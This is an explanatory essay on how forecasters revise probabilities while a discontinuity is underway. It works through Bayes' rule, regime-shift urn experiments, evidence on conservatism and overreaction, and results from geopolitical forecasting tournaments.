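# How forecasters update while a discontinuity is already underway

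## What it means to update during a discontinuity

Forecasters usually do well by assuming that next month will look like last month plus a bit of trend. That assumption fails during a discontinuity, which is a change much larger or faster than the previous trend suggested. The cause is often a regime shift, a change in the process that generates the data, so the old pattern no longer predicts new observations. Financial crises, revolutions and epidemics have all begun this way. Some researchers expect the same of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, usually because AI speeds up AI research.

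Updating is hard after a change has begun but before anybody can be sure of it, because early evidence is thin and looks much like earlier noise that came to nothing. A forecaster who updates slowly lengthens the detection delay (the time between the start of a change and the moment an observer concludes that it has started). A forecaster can also raise a false alarm by concluding that a change has started when it has not. Anyone can shorten the delay by believing every rumour, so speed alone is a poor measure of good updating. Forecasters need a standard for how far a given piece of evidence should move a forecast, and probability theory supplies one.

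### Odds, base rates and likelihood ratios

When a good forecaster gives events a 20% probability, about one in five of them should happen. Odds express the same information by comparing the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, which makes updating easier. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 50% is 1 to 1, and 1% is 1 to 99. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

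A sensible starting number usually comes from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If one in a hundred episodes that looked like this one turned into something big, the forecast starts at 1%. People easily ignore base rates. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some participants heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard that the numbers were reversed. The odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high among participants told there were 70 engineers, but the two groups of participants gave essentially the same answers. Both groups answered 50% even when a sketch had no bearing on the question.

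Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the change has begun than if it has not. The rule for using it, Bayes' rule, is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of weeks when a change is underway and in 20% of weeks when none is. Seeing the sign has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, so it triples the odds that a change is underway. A week without the sign has a ratio of 40/80, or 1/2, so it halves those odds. Even an alarming sign should not change the forecast if it is equally common either way, because its ratio is 1.

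### Five weeks or nine

A forecaster who starts with a 1% probability that a change is underway, and then sees the warning sign every week, triples the odds each time. They go from 1:99 to 3:99, 9:99, 27:99 and, in week 4, 81:99, which is a probability of 45%. The forecast first passes 50% in week 5, when the odds reach 243:99, or 71%.

A second forecaster sees the same signs but underreacts, revising the forecast less than the evidence warrants. This forecaster multiplies the odds each week by only the square root of 3, about 1.73, instead of 3, and so takes two weeks to make the revision that one week of evidence warrants.

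| Week | Correct forecast | Forecast using the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 21% | 5% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% |
| 5 | 71% | 14% |
| 6 | 88% | 21% |
| 7 | 96% | 32% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 45% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 59% |

The slow forecaster passes 50% in week 9. A forecaster who raises each likelihood ratio to the power *c* reaches even odds after ln 99 / (*c* × ln 3) weeks, which is 4.2 weeks when *c* = 1 and 8.4 weeks when *c* = ½.

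If the event doubles in size every week, it becomes sixteen times larger in the four weeks between week 5 and week 9, so an outbreak of 100 cases grows to 1,600.

In the early rows, the move from 1% to 3% looks trivial beside the later move from 45% to 71%, but both reflect the same amount of evidence. A forecaster who waits for a move of ten or twenty percentage points before taking notice will have ignored the first two weeks of evidence.

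Overreaction means revising a forecast more than the evidence warrants. A forecaster who squares each likelihood ratio multiplies the odds by 9 every week and reaches 88% in week 3, two weeks before the correct forecast passes 50%. If the change turns out to be real, this forecaster will look brilliant. But among 10,000 situations that look alike at the start, with a change underway in 100 of them, the sign will appear in each of the first three weeks in about 22 of those 100 and, by chance, in about 79 of the other 9,900. The correct forecast is therefore about 22 out of 101, the 21% in the table, and no change is underway in about four out of five cases where the forecaster announces 88%. After five straight weeks of signs, there are roughly eight real cases for every three false ones, so the evidence supports waiting until then to forecast that a change is more likely than not.

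The arithmetic assumes that each week's sign is separate evidence. Five news stories that repeat one measurement justify only one multiplication, and counting them as five can quickly lead to a false alarm. The arithmetic also assumes that the forecaster knows the 60% and the 20%. In a real discontinuity those figures are guesses, and people are prone to system neglect, which means they focus on the signals and give too little weight to how reliable the signals are and how often change occurs.

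The square root is a fairly harsh assumption. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths. Participants underreacted to strong signals but overreacted to weak ones, and treated the very weakest as twice as strong as they were. The switch came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. On the fitted curve, people treat a ratio of 3 as roughly 2.6, and a forecaster who erred by only that much would still pass 50% in week 5. But participants also gave too little weight to the number of signals, and a discontinuity produces many signals in a row. The researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. If it holds in a crisis, the same person might overreact while the evidence is faint and then update too slowly once it is strong.

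### Anchoring

One common explanation for slow updating is anchoring, or staying too close to a starting number such as one's previous forecast. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

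Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the problem of fast growth. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product written in descending order. The median guess was 512 for the ascending version and 2,250 for the descending one. The correct answer is 40,320. They proposed that people work out the first few steps and then adjust too little. People could easily underestimate something that has just begun to multiply in the same way.

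Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a previous forecast contains information, so staying near it is often right. In the example above, the correct forecaster stays below 10% for two weeks while the signs accumulate. Forecasters are anchoring only when they stay closer to the previous forecast than the evidence justifies.

### Four reasons for being late

A published forecast that first passes 50% in week 9 could come from the slow forecaster in the table or from people who did not update the way that forecaster did.

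Perhaps the data arrived late. If each sign takes four weeks to reach the forecaster, someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly also passes 50% in week 9. Official statistics are often late. *Information, Measurement, and Prediction in Economics* (1979) describes economic series that are published long after the periods they cover and then heavily revised. Early figures can also be inaccurate. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, documented large errors in the preliminary figures for US gross national product, so forecasters who had those figures still did not know the true value.

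The forecaster may instead have responded correctly to weak evidence. If the sign is only 1.73 times as likely when a change is underway as when one isn't, the right-hand column of the table is exactly the correct forecast. An observer can't tell from the forecasts alone whether this is the case or the forecaster underreacted to strong evidence. The observer has to estimate the likelihood ratio independently, using only what people could have known at the time. Hindsight makes that difficult because a sign that preceded a catastrophe looks stronger afterwards.

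Underreaction proper is what remains when the evidence was both available and strong, and the forecaster still moved too little.

The last possibility is that the forecaster believed in the change but did not say so. An analyst may privately put its probability at 71% in week 5 but publish nothing above 50% until week 9, because they fear looking foolish alone, starting a panic or contradicting an employer. In that case the published forecasts misrepresent what the analyst believed, and private memos or personal bets are better evidence.

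The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are very different. Faster reporting does not help an analyst who is afraid to speak, and training in Bayes' rule does not strengthen a weak signal.

A bad starting probability can cause the same delay. A forecaster who begins at 0.01% instead of 1%, and then updates correctly on the original evidence, also passes 50% in week 9. The forecaster made that error before the change began, when choosing the base rate, so it would be unfair to call it slow updating.

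### Why good revisions are hard to predict

If a forecaster expects to be at 5% next week, the forecast should be 5% today. Whatever justifies the expected move is already known, so it belongs in the current number. In the worked example, the forecaster at 1% has a 20.4% chance of seeing the sign and rising to 2.9%, and a 79.6% chance of not seeing it and falling to 0.5%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 1%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this property to build tests of rational updating that work even when nobody knows what the right forecast was.

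The property concerns the average move. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that the size of a move can be predictable, because someone who has already seen most of the evidence can expect the next revision to be small.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the idea into a standard for published forecasts. A forecast is efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. A weaker version requires only that forecasters use the information in their own past forecasts. Their earlier revisions should then be uncorrelated with both their next revision and their eventual error. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another. Nordhaus's explanation was that we "break the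 good or bad news to ourselves slowly" (quoted in Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2013, *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts*). Economists have since run regressions of this kind on many countries' growth forecasts, and *Martingale Score* (2025) uses questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket to look for language models that stick to their initial beliefs.

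A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to suspect underreaction, but one case isn't enough to establish it. The correct forecaster in the table also revises upward every week, because the sign of change happened to appear every week. When a change is underway, the sign will appear five weeks in a row about one time in thirteen.

Augenblick and Rabin show that a single forecast record can give strong grounds for saying that a forecaster moved too much, but not too little, since a forecaster who barely moved may have received little information. They measure movement by squaring each change in a forecast and adding up the squares. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which takes about eight swings between 20% and 80%.

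Choosing cases by their outcome is also misleading. The average revision is zero only across all the situations the forecaster might be in, including the many where nothing happens. In the cases where the change was real, the correct forecast in the example rises in its first week from 1% to an average of about 2%. A historian who collects famous discontinuities will therefore find forecasts that kept rising, even if every forecaster was perfect. The comparison should also include episodes in which similar signs appeared but no discontinuity followed.

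The consensus forecast, the average or median of many forecasters' predictions, can move slowly in one direction while individual forecasters behave quite differently. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. This can happen because each forecaster has different pieces of the evidence, and the consensus catches up only as those pieces spread.

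### What a forecast made once can show

Updating requires at least two forecasts of the same event. *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985), the working-paper version of Nordhaus's efficiency study, contrasts successive revisions of one forecast with a series of forecasts about different events, which most studies of accuracy had used. Researchers can use such a series to measure how often forecasters miss, but not how they respond to news, because it contains no revisions.

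Suppose an expert predicts in 2016 that machines will reach some milestone in 2040, and they reach it in 2024. The sixteen-year gap measures how surprising the result was given the 2016 forecast. Either the expert's model of progress was wrong in 2016 or something improbable happened. But the gap doesn't show how the expert updated after 2016. The expert may have moved the date to 2025 as soon as the first strong results came out, or may have repeated "2040" until the day before the milestone. Distinguishing these cases requires the expert's later forecasts, with dates, and a record of the evidence available at the time of each one.

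## Laboratory experiments on detecting a change

Laboratory experiments make it much easier to tell why a forecaster is slow to update. The experimenter knows when the change happened, can tell participants exactly how reliable each signal is, and can calculate the correct forecast at every step. Late data and fear of looking foolish have little effect. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) introduced the task that several later studies have used.

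### Two urns and a hidden switch

A computer draws coloured balls from an urn, one per period. It starts with a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before every draw, including the first, there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to a blue urn with the proportions reversed. Participants see each ball but not the urn, and after each draw they state the probability that the switch has happened. The screen shows the contents of both urns and the chance of switching throughout, so participants have the information needed to calculate the correct probability.

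Suppose the red urn is 80% red, the blue urn is 80% blue, and the chance of switching from red to blue is 10% per period. A blue ball is then four times as likely after the switch as before it, a likelihood ratio of 4. Before the first ball, the odds that the computer has switched are 1 to 9. If a blue ball is drawn, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

The computer then has another chance to switch, so the probability rises by a tenth of the remaining 69%, to about 38%, before anyone sees the second ball. If that ball is also blue, the odds multiply by 4 again and the probability reaches 71%. A third blue ball would raise it to 92%, while a red one would lower it to 41%.

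In the earlier example of weekly warning signs, the change either was or wasn't underway from the start. Here it can begin at any time, so the passing of time is a reason to raise the estimated probability that it has begun. If the computer has a 10% chance of switching each period, it will have switched by the tenth ball in 65% of sequences.

The same sequence of draws can justify very different forecasts, depending on how informative each draw is and how likely a change is. Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding under- and over-reaction*, use the sequence red, blue, blue, drawn from a mostly red urn that may be switched for a mostly blue one. If the urns are split 60/40 and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%, the correct probability that the switch has happened by the third draw is 10%. With a 90/10 split and a 20% chance, it is 97%. With a 60/40 split and a 20% chance, or a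 90/10 split and a 2% chance, it is between 60% and 70%.

### How one habit produces both errors

Massey and Wu used "system" to mean the contents of the urns and the chance of switching between them. They predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls drawn and too little to the system that produced them, a pattern they called system neglect.

Someone who sees red, blue, blue and always puts the chance that the system has changed at 50% would overreact in some settings and underreact in others. That estimate is 40 percentage points too high when signals are noisy and change is rare, and 47 points too low when signals are precise and change is common.

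The prediction is only about how settings compare, so a very cautious person could underreact in every setting and still fit it, as long as they underreact most when signals are precise and change is common.

Massey and Wu adapted the idea from Griffin and Tversky (1992), who had studied evidence about things that do not change. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and the question is whether it favours heads or tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence for heads than getting four in five, though it looks less convincing, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters. The surplus is four in the longer run and three in the shorter one, which gives likelihood ratios of about 30 and 13. People notice the proportion of heads and give too little weight to the number of flips.

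### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. Massey and Wu combined three likelihood ratios (1.5, 3 and 9) with four chances of switching (2%, 5%, 10% and 20%) to make 12 systems, and paid participants according to their accuracy. They compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule required given the participant's previous answer, so that earlier errors were not counted again.

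After seeing a blue ball, the median participant raised their estimate of the probability that a change had occurred by 8.4 points, when the correct rise was 15.8. The gap was widest when signals were most precise and change was most common, with participants moving 11.6 points instead of 23.1. They moved 2.2 points instead of 5.6 when signals were noisiest and change was rarest.

Median responses showed underreaction in 11 of the 12 systems, and so little overreaction in absolute terms. Using averages instead, Massey and Wu found overreaction in six systems and underreaction in six, presumably because some participants made very large jumps. The trend from noisy, stable systems to precise, unstable ones appears with both measures and is the better-supported result.

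Random mistakes could produce some of that slope, because almost any mistake is an underestimate when the correct answer is close to 100%. For the second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, Massey and Wu therefore built sequences for which the correct final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every system. For example, the correct answer was 41% after three reds and then three blues in a system with noisy signals and rare change, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a system with more precise signals and more common change. Participants still tended to answer too high in the first kind of system and too low in the second. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

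In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, against 69% for someone using Bayes' rule. They changed their prediction in 16.1% of periods, when 11.3% would have been correct, so this time they overreacted overall.

Massey and Wu also calculated how likely it was that the switch had happened when students first predicted blue. The average was only 11% where signals were noisiest and change was rarest, and 90% where signals were most precise and change was most common. The 90% was partly unavoidable, unlike the 11%. With such precise signals, a single blue ball raises the correct probability from under 25% to over 75%, so even a perfect forecaster would first predict blue at well above 50%.

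People from the same university thus seemed to update too slowly when they gave probabilities and too readily when they made yes-or-no predictions. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability anchor on their last answer and adjust it in small steps, which they can't do when choosing between two colours. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found a related difference using other tasks. Participants underreacted when they judged the underlying state and overreacted when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. Asking economists for the probability of a recession may therefore produce a different bias from asking them for next year's growth rate.

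### How strong is the neglect?

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the probability task with 30 people, who each did it once outside a brain scanner and once inside. Like Massey and Wu, they estimated the chance of switching and the likelihood ratio that best explained participants' answers. The table compares those estimates with the figures shown on the screen.

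| Figure on the screen | Treated as, 2005 experiment | Treated as, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of switching | not used | 3.7% |
| 2% | 3.4% | not used |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 10% | not used |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In the 2026 experiment, participants treated a tenfold difference in the chance of switching as less than twofold, and did the same with a sixfold difference in the likelihood ratio. They were closer to ignoring the system than to using it correctly.

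People who were insensitive to the chance of switching were not especially insensitive to the reliability of the signals. Consistent with this, brain scans linked sensitivity to reliability with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, and sensitivity to the chance of switching with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. These correlations were mostly around 0.4 or 0.5 in size and came from 30 people, so the evidence is fairly rough.

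Habits other than the inattention implied by the word "neglect" could produce much the same results. In the reviews published with the study by Wang and colleagues, one reviewer pointed out that participants might pull each figure towards the average of all the figures they had seen in the experiment. They might also shift their answers towards 50%, or have trouble with probabilities presented as percentages. A shift towards 50% can't explain the colour predictions, because nobody reported a probability in that experiment. The pull towards an average is harder to rule out, because the participants in all these experiments saw many systems.

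*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) used the same 12 systems as the first experiment but showed each of its 240 participants only one, with 20 people per system. These participants could not average across systems, yet 41 of 48 comparisons between groups still went in the direction that system neglect predicts. However, people who saw only the noisiest signals gave them almost exactly the right weight from the beginning, whereas participants who saw all three kinds had treated a ratio of 1.5 as about 2. Some of the original overreaction to noisy signals therefore probably came from mixing systems.

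### Does practice help?

Li and colleagues mainly tested whether people improve with experience. Each participant judged 20 sequences of ten balls and learned after each sequence whether and when the switch had happened. Participants earned 84.2% of what someone using Bayes' rule would have earned in the first four sequences, and 86.6% in the last four. Earnings tended to rise over time for 58% of participants, slightly more than chance would predict.

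People improved mostly when signals were precise. With noisy signals they learned very little, and in one such system they got slightly worse, though that could easily have been chance.

Li and colleagues think the reason is contradictory feedback. With noisy signals, a red ball often follows the first blue one, so a participant who had correctly raised the probability seems to have been wrong. How often this happened accounted for 40% of the variation in learning between systems, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only 12 systems.

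This result weakens the hope that experience will correct the problem outside the laboratory. Each participant completed 20 episodes in one sitting, under fixed rules, with a definitive answer after each. An economist might live through three or four severe recessions in a career, each under different conditions, and colleagues may still disagree about when each one became foreseeable.

### Conservatism and the strength of signals

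Psychologists had an older explanation for slow updating. Ward Edwards's *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968) describes a simpler task in which nothing changes. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Four more reds than blues gives a likelihood ratio of about 30, so the probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%.

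Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one observation should. An answer of 70% to 80% corresponds to raising the correct likelihood ratio to a power of 0.25 to 0.41. In the earlier example of weekly warning signs, a forecaster that conservative would take 10 to 17 weeks to reach even odds, instead of about four.

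Conservatism long looked like the general rule, partly because of the signals researchers chose. Augenblick and colleagues point to a 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin that lists over 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers on tasks of this kind. None used a signal weaker than a 60/40 split, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their own experiment, which used decks of cards instead of bags, revealed the overreaction to weak signals described earlier by testing ratios as low as about 1.02. Massey and Wu note some sign of this in Edwards's data, where participants overreacted when the split was only 55/45. In the table above, too, people overreacted to a ratio of 1.5 and underreacted to a ratio of 9.

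The misjudgment also affects which information people seek. Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing. When the split was 52.5/47.5 or 55/45, most participants bought at least one card, although the cards were nearly worthless and overpriced. When the split was 73/27, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity about the cards or a preference for middling options may explain some of this. But an analyst with the same habits would read too many rumours and commission too few good surveys.

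### Underestimating exponential growth

Unlike the urn task, where nothing grows after the switch, epidemics and bank runs grow after they start, so a forecaster who notices the change promptly can still be badly wrong about what comes next.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an estimate below 10% of the correct value. Errors were larger when the series grew faster.

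In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who expects the last increase of 93 to repeat at each step would answer 613, less than a tenth of that.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved people's estimates. But their participants relied on intuition, which a forecaster with a calculator or a logarithmic chart doesn't have to do. The result is most relevant to people who react to a rising count, such as cases in a new epidemic, before anyone has modelled it.

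This error is distinct from underreaction to a signal, but the two can look alike in a forecaster's record. Someone who never believed the process had changed will publish a series of forecasts that are too low, and so will someone who accepted the change at once but projected it in a straight line.

### When nobody knows the odds

Massey and Wu told participants the chance of a switch and the contents of the urns. Real forecasters have to estimate the equivalents themselves, so an update that would be a mistake in the experiment may be reasonable for them.

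In the earlier example of red, blue, blue, the correct answer ranged from 10% to 97% across four systems. For a forecaster who cannot tell which system is producing the balls and considers all four equally likely beforehand, the correct answer is about 62%, whichever system it is. This comes from weighting each system by how well it explains the sequence. Although this forecaster makes no error, they appear to neglect the system completely, overreacting badly in the noisy, stable system and underreacting in the precise, unstable one.

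Real forecasters can be faulted for system neglect only if they treated unlike situations alike and had some way to tell them apart, such as a history of how often similar changes occurred or records of how often the same warning sign had been a false alarm. Such records often exist, and neglecting them is a real failure, but they may not exist for something unprecedented.

Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) that found system neglect in time series that change continuously. These are closer to the sales or price data of ordinary forecasting than coloured balls are. But decisions may follow a different pattern from beliefs. In *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) studied prices in experimental insurance markets. System neglect appeared when people started with a low probability of a regime shift and vanished when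 they started with a high one. The researchers argue that attitudes to risk also shift as warning signs arrive, which strengthens the pattern in the first case and weakens it in the second.

The best test with real money comes from Augenblick and colleagues, who analysed over 5 million sports bets on more than 20,000 events and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500. Nobody told these traders how reliable the news was. The researchers did not know either, so they relied on the fact that, when a probability *p* is updated correctly, its squared moves should on average equal the fall in *p* × (1 − *p*), a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news reveals little, and too little close to the outcome, when news is informative. For the options, the reversal came about two weeks before expiry.

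Prices also reflect attitudes to risk, and time to the outcome is only a proxy for the strength of the news. These markets have fixed end dates and well-understood rules. They are good evidence that the bias persists when stakes are high and traders are experienced, but weaker evidence about regime shifts.

The experiments suggest that people are more likely to overreact to the early signs of a major discontinuity and to underreact later, once the signs are clear. Major discontinuities are rare and their early signs are usually noisy, and participants overreacted most under those conditions. A society could therefore have too many false alarms in ordinary years and still be slow to recognise a real change.

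Real events differ from the urn experiments in other ways. Participants knew that there were only two possible regimes and exactly what the new one would look like, whereas the first people to see a new disease or a new kind of financial failure have to work out what they are looking at. Participants also had no stake in the red urn, unlike the traditional shop owner in Massey and Wu's example, who may be slower than an online rival to accept that retail has changed. Changing course also costs money, so it can be reasonable to wait for more evidence before acting than Bayes' rule requires for believing that a change has happened.

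## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments lack the main advantage of the urn experiments, because nobody can calculate the correct probability that a president will lose power by May. But they record how thousands of people revise forecasts about real events over months. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best-studied tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

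*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could revise their answers as often as they wished until a question closed. The project paid them $150 or $250 a year regardless of their accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best. The most accurate 2% became "superforecasters" and worked together in teams the following year.

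The project graded forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Each forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it, and the score for a question was the average of the daily scores.

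### Small steps, taken often

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from all four years. Its main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

The researchers separately measured how often forecasters entered a new estimate, how far they moved each time, and how often they restated their previous estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power at 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Their update frequency is three, counting the first forecast but not the repeated one. Their average update size is 28 percentage points, the mean of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall. One of their four entries restates the previous forecast.

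The average participant updated their forecast only once per question, by about 20 points, although half the questions stayed open for 81 days or more.

Atanasov and colleagues measured each forecaster's habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that the same forecasts were not used to measure both. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36.

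| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average update size | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries restating the last forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters made frequent, small revisions. People who often returned to a question and resubmitted the same forecast did slightly worse. They were no more likely than others to make small updates, so leaving a forecast unchanged and revising it in small steps seem to be different habits.

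Small updates were mostly a sign of an accurate first forecast. Forecasters who made them started out much more accurate, and by the last third of a question's life, update size no longer predicted accuracy. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but ended up much more accurate, so update frequency is better evidence than update size that a forecaster was responding to news.

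On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Mellers and colleagues report average scores of 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. The comparison is rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer.

To test whether people would have done better with smaller updates, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. With updates 30% larger, the Assad forecaster would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. Shrinking all updates made scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by 0.3%, and about 65% of participants would have gained from larger updates. The typical forecaster therefore underreacted slightly, and simply telling people to make smaller updates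 would have made them less accurate.

### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned about half its forecasters to roughly an hour of training each season. The course taught them to find base rates, combine conflicting sources and update on new information. Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* gives the example of two polls that disagree about which candidate is ahead. A forecaster should usually average them, though many people believe the poll they like.

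Training improved accuracy by about 8–10%. Trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller, although the course did not include instructions to do so. They updated 15% more often, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%). This estimate is less secure than the effect of training itself, because the project randomised who took the course but not how much people changed their forecasts. Learning to use base rates may have improved first forecasts, which left less to correct later. That would fit the finding that people who made small updates had good first forecasts.

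### Testing movement against uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test suits the tournament because it doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. It checks whether a forecast's movement (the sum of its squared changes) equals, on average, the fall in its uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a forecast probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecast of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Suppose no news arrives until the outcome is known. One time in ten the forecast jumps to 100%, a squared change of 0.81, and nine times in ten it falls to 0%, a squared change of 0.01. The average movement is 0.081 + 0.009, which is 0.09.

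The result is the same if news arrives before the outcome. Suppose a report will raise the forecast from 10% to 50% one time in five and lower it to 0% otherwise. In the first case, movement is 0.16 for the rise to 50% and another 0.25 when the outcome is known, for a total of 0.41. In the second case, it is 0.01. The average is one-fifth of 0.41 plus four-fifths of 0.01, which is again 0.09.

If forecasters update correctly, their forecasts should move, on average, as much as their uncertainty falls. Overreaction tends to produce more movement than that, and underreaction less. Augenblick and Rabin tested 3,408 forecasters from the tournament and found 20% too much movement. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Atanasov and colleagues separately calculated that the excess came mostly from people who made large updates, while those who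 made small ones came close to the correct amount.

Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that the algorithm relied on up to ten years of past games, which would be a poor guide if the sport had changed.

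Tournament forecasters showed excess movement, yet most would have gained from larger updates. Both findings can hold because a forecaster can swing back and forth too much and still finish too close to the starting point. The movement test counts every reversal along the way, while enlarging every update by 30% puts the last forecast 30% further from the first, unless a forecast reaches 0% or 100%.

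Overconfident first forecasts can also cause excess movement. If someone starts at 10% when the evidence supports 30%, then corrects to 30%, their movement will average 0.25 by the time the outcome is known, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.09. The error was in the first forecast, not the correction. The 20% excess is good evidence that something was wrong with the forecasts, but weaker evidence that people overreacted to news.

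The test also does not measure whether forecasters were following events, which is a serious limitation for studying how they recognise a discontinuity. In the example with no news, a forecaster who read nothing and stayed at a correct base rate of 10% until the end would pass perfectly.

### When the world jumps

Among the tournament questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, 77% ended with the status quo intact, and most asked whether something would happen by a deadline. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days, and is equally likely on any day until it happens, its chance should fall to about 11% by day 50 if nothing has happened. A forecaster can therefore score well by lowering the estimate a little every week, without learning how to respond to a sudden change.

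Some of the training also suited this environment. One version that Mellers and colleagues tested in the first year taught forecasters not to predict too much change. In a regime shift, the same advice could lead a forecaster to start with too low a probability of change.

Atanasov and colleagues thought this problem was unlikely to explain their results. They noted that the questions covered volatile settings, including the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and they tested different kinds of question separately. On deadline questions that ended in the status quo, people whose updates were one standard deviation larger scored 0.087 standard deviations worse. On all other questions, they scored 0.028 standard deviations worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

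They conclude that their findings would hold even if more questions had ended in change, but these figures can't support that. The figures also don't show that small updates stop being useful, because the second estimate came from only 165 people, compared with 482 for the first, and mixed questions that ended in change with questions that had no deadline or no clear status quo. The advantage of frequent updating changed less between the two groups of questions, at 0.053 standard deviations in the first group and 0.045 in the second.

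A better defence of incremental updating is that small steps can add up quickly. A forecaster who starts at 5% and doubles the odds every day passes 95% on the ninth day without moving more than 17 percentage points at once. The average step is about 10 points, close to the superforecasters' average of 11.

But this requires an update every day. Superforecasters averaged about five forecasts per question, or four updates, and four 11-point updates cover only 44 points. They may well have updated more often when there was more news. A small average can also include large moves. Someone who averages 10-point updates on 49 questions and makes one 60-point update on the fiftieth averages 11 points across all 50.

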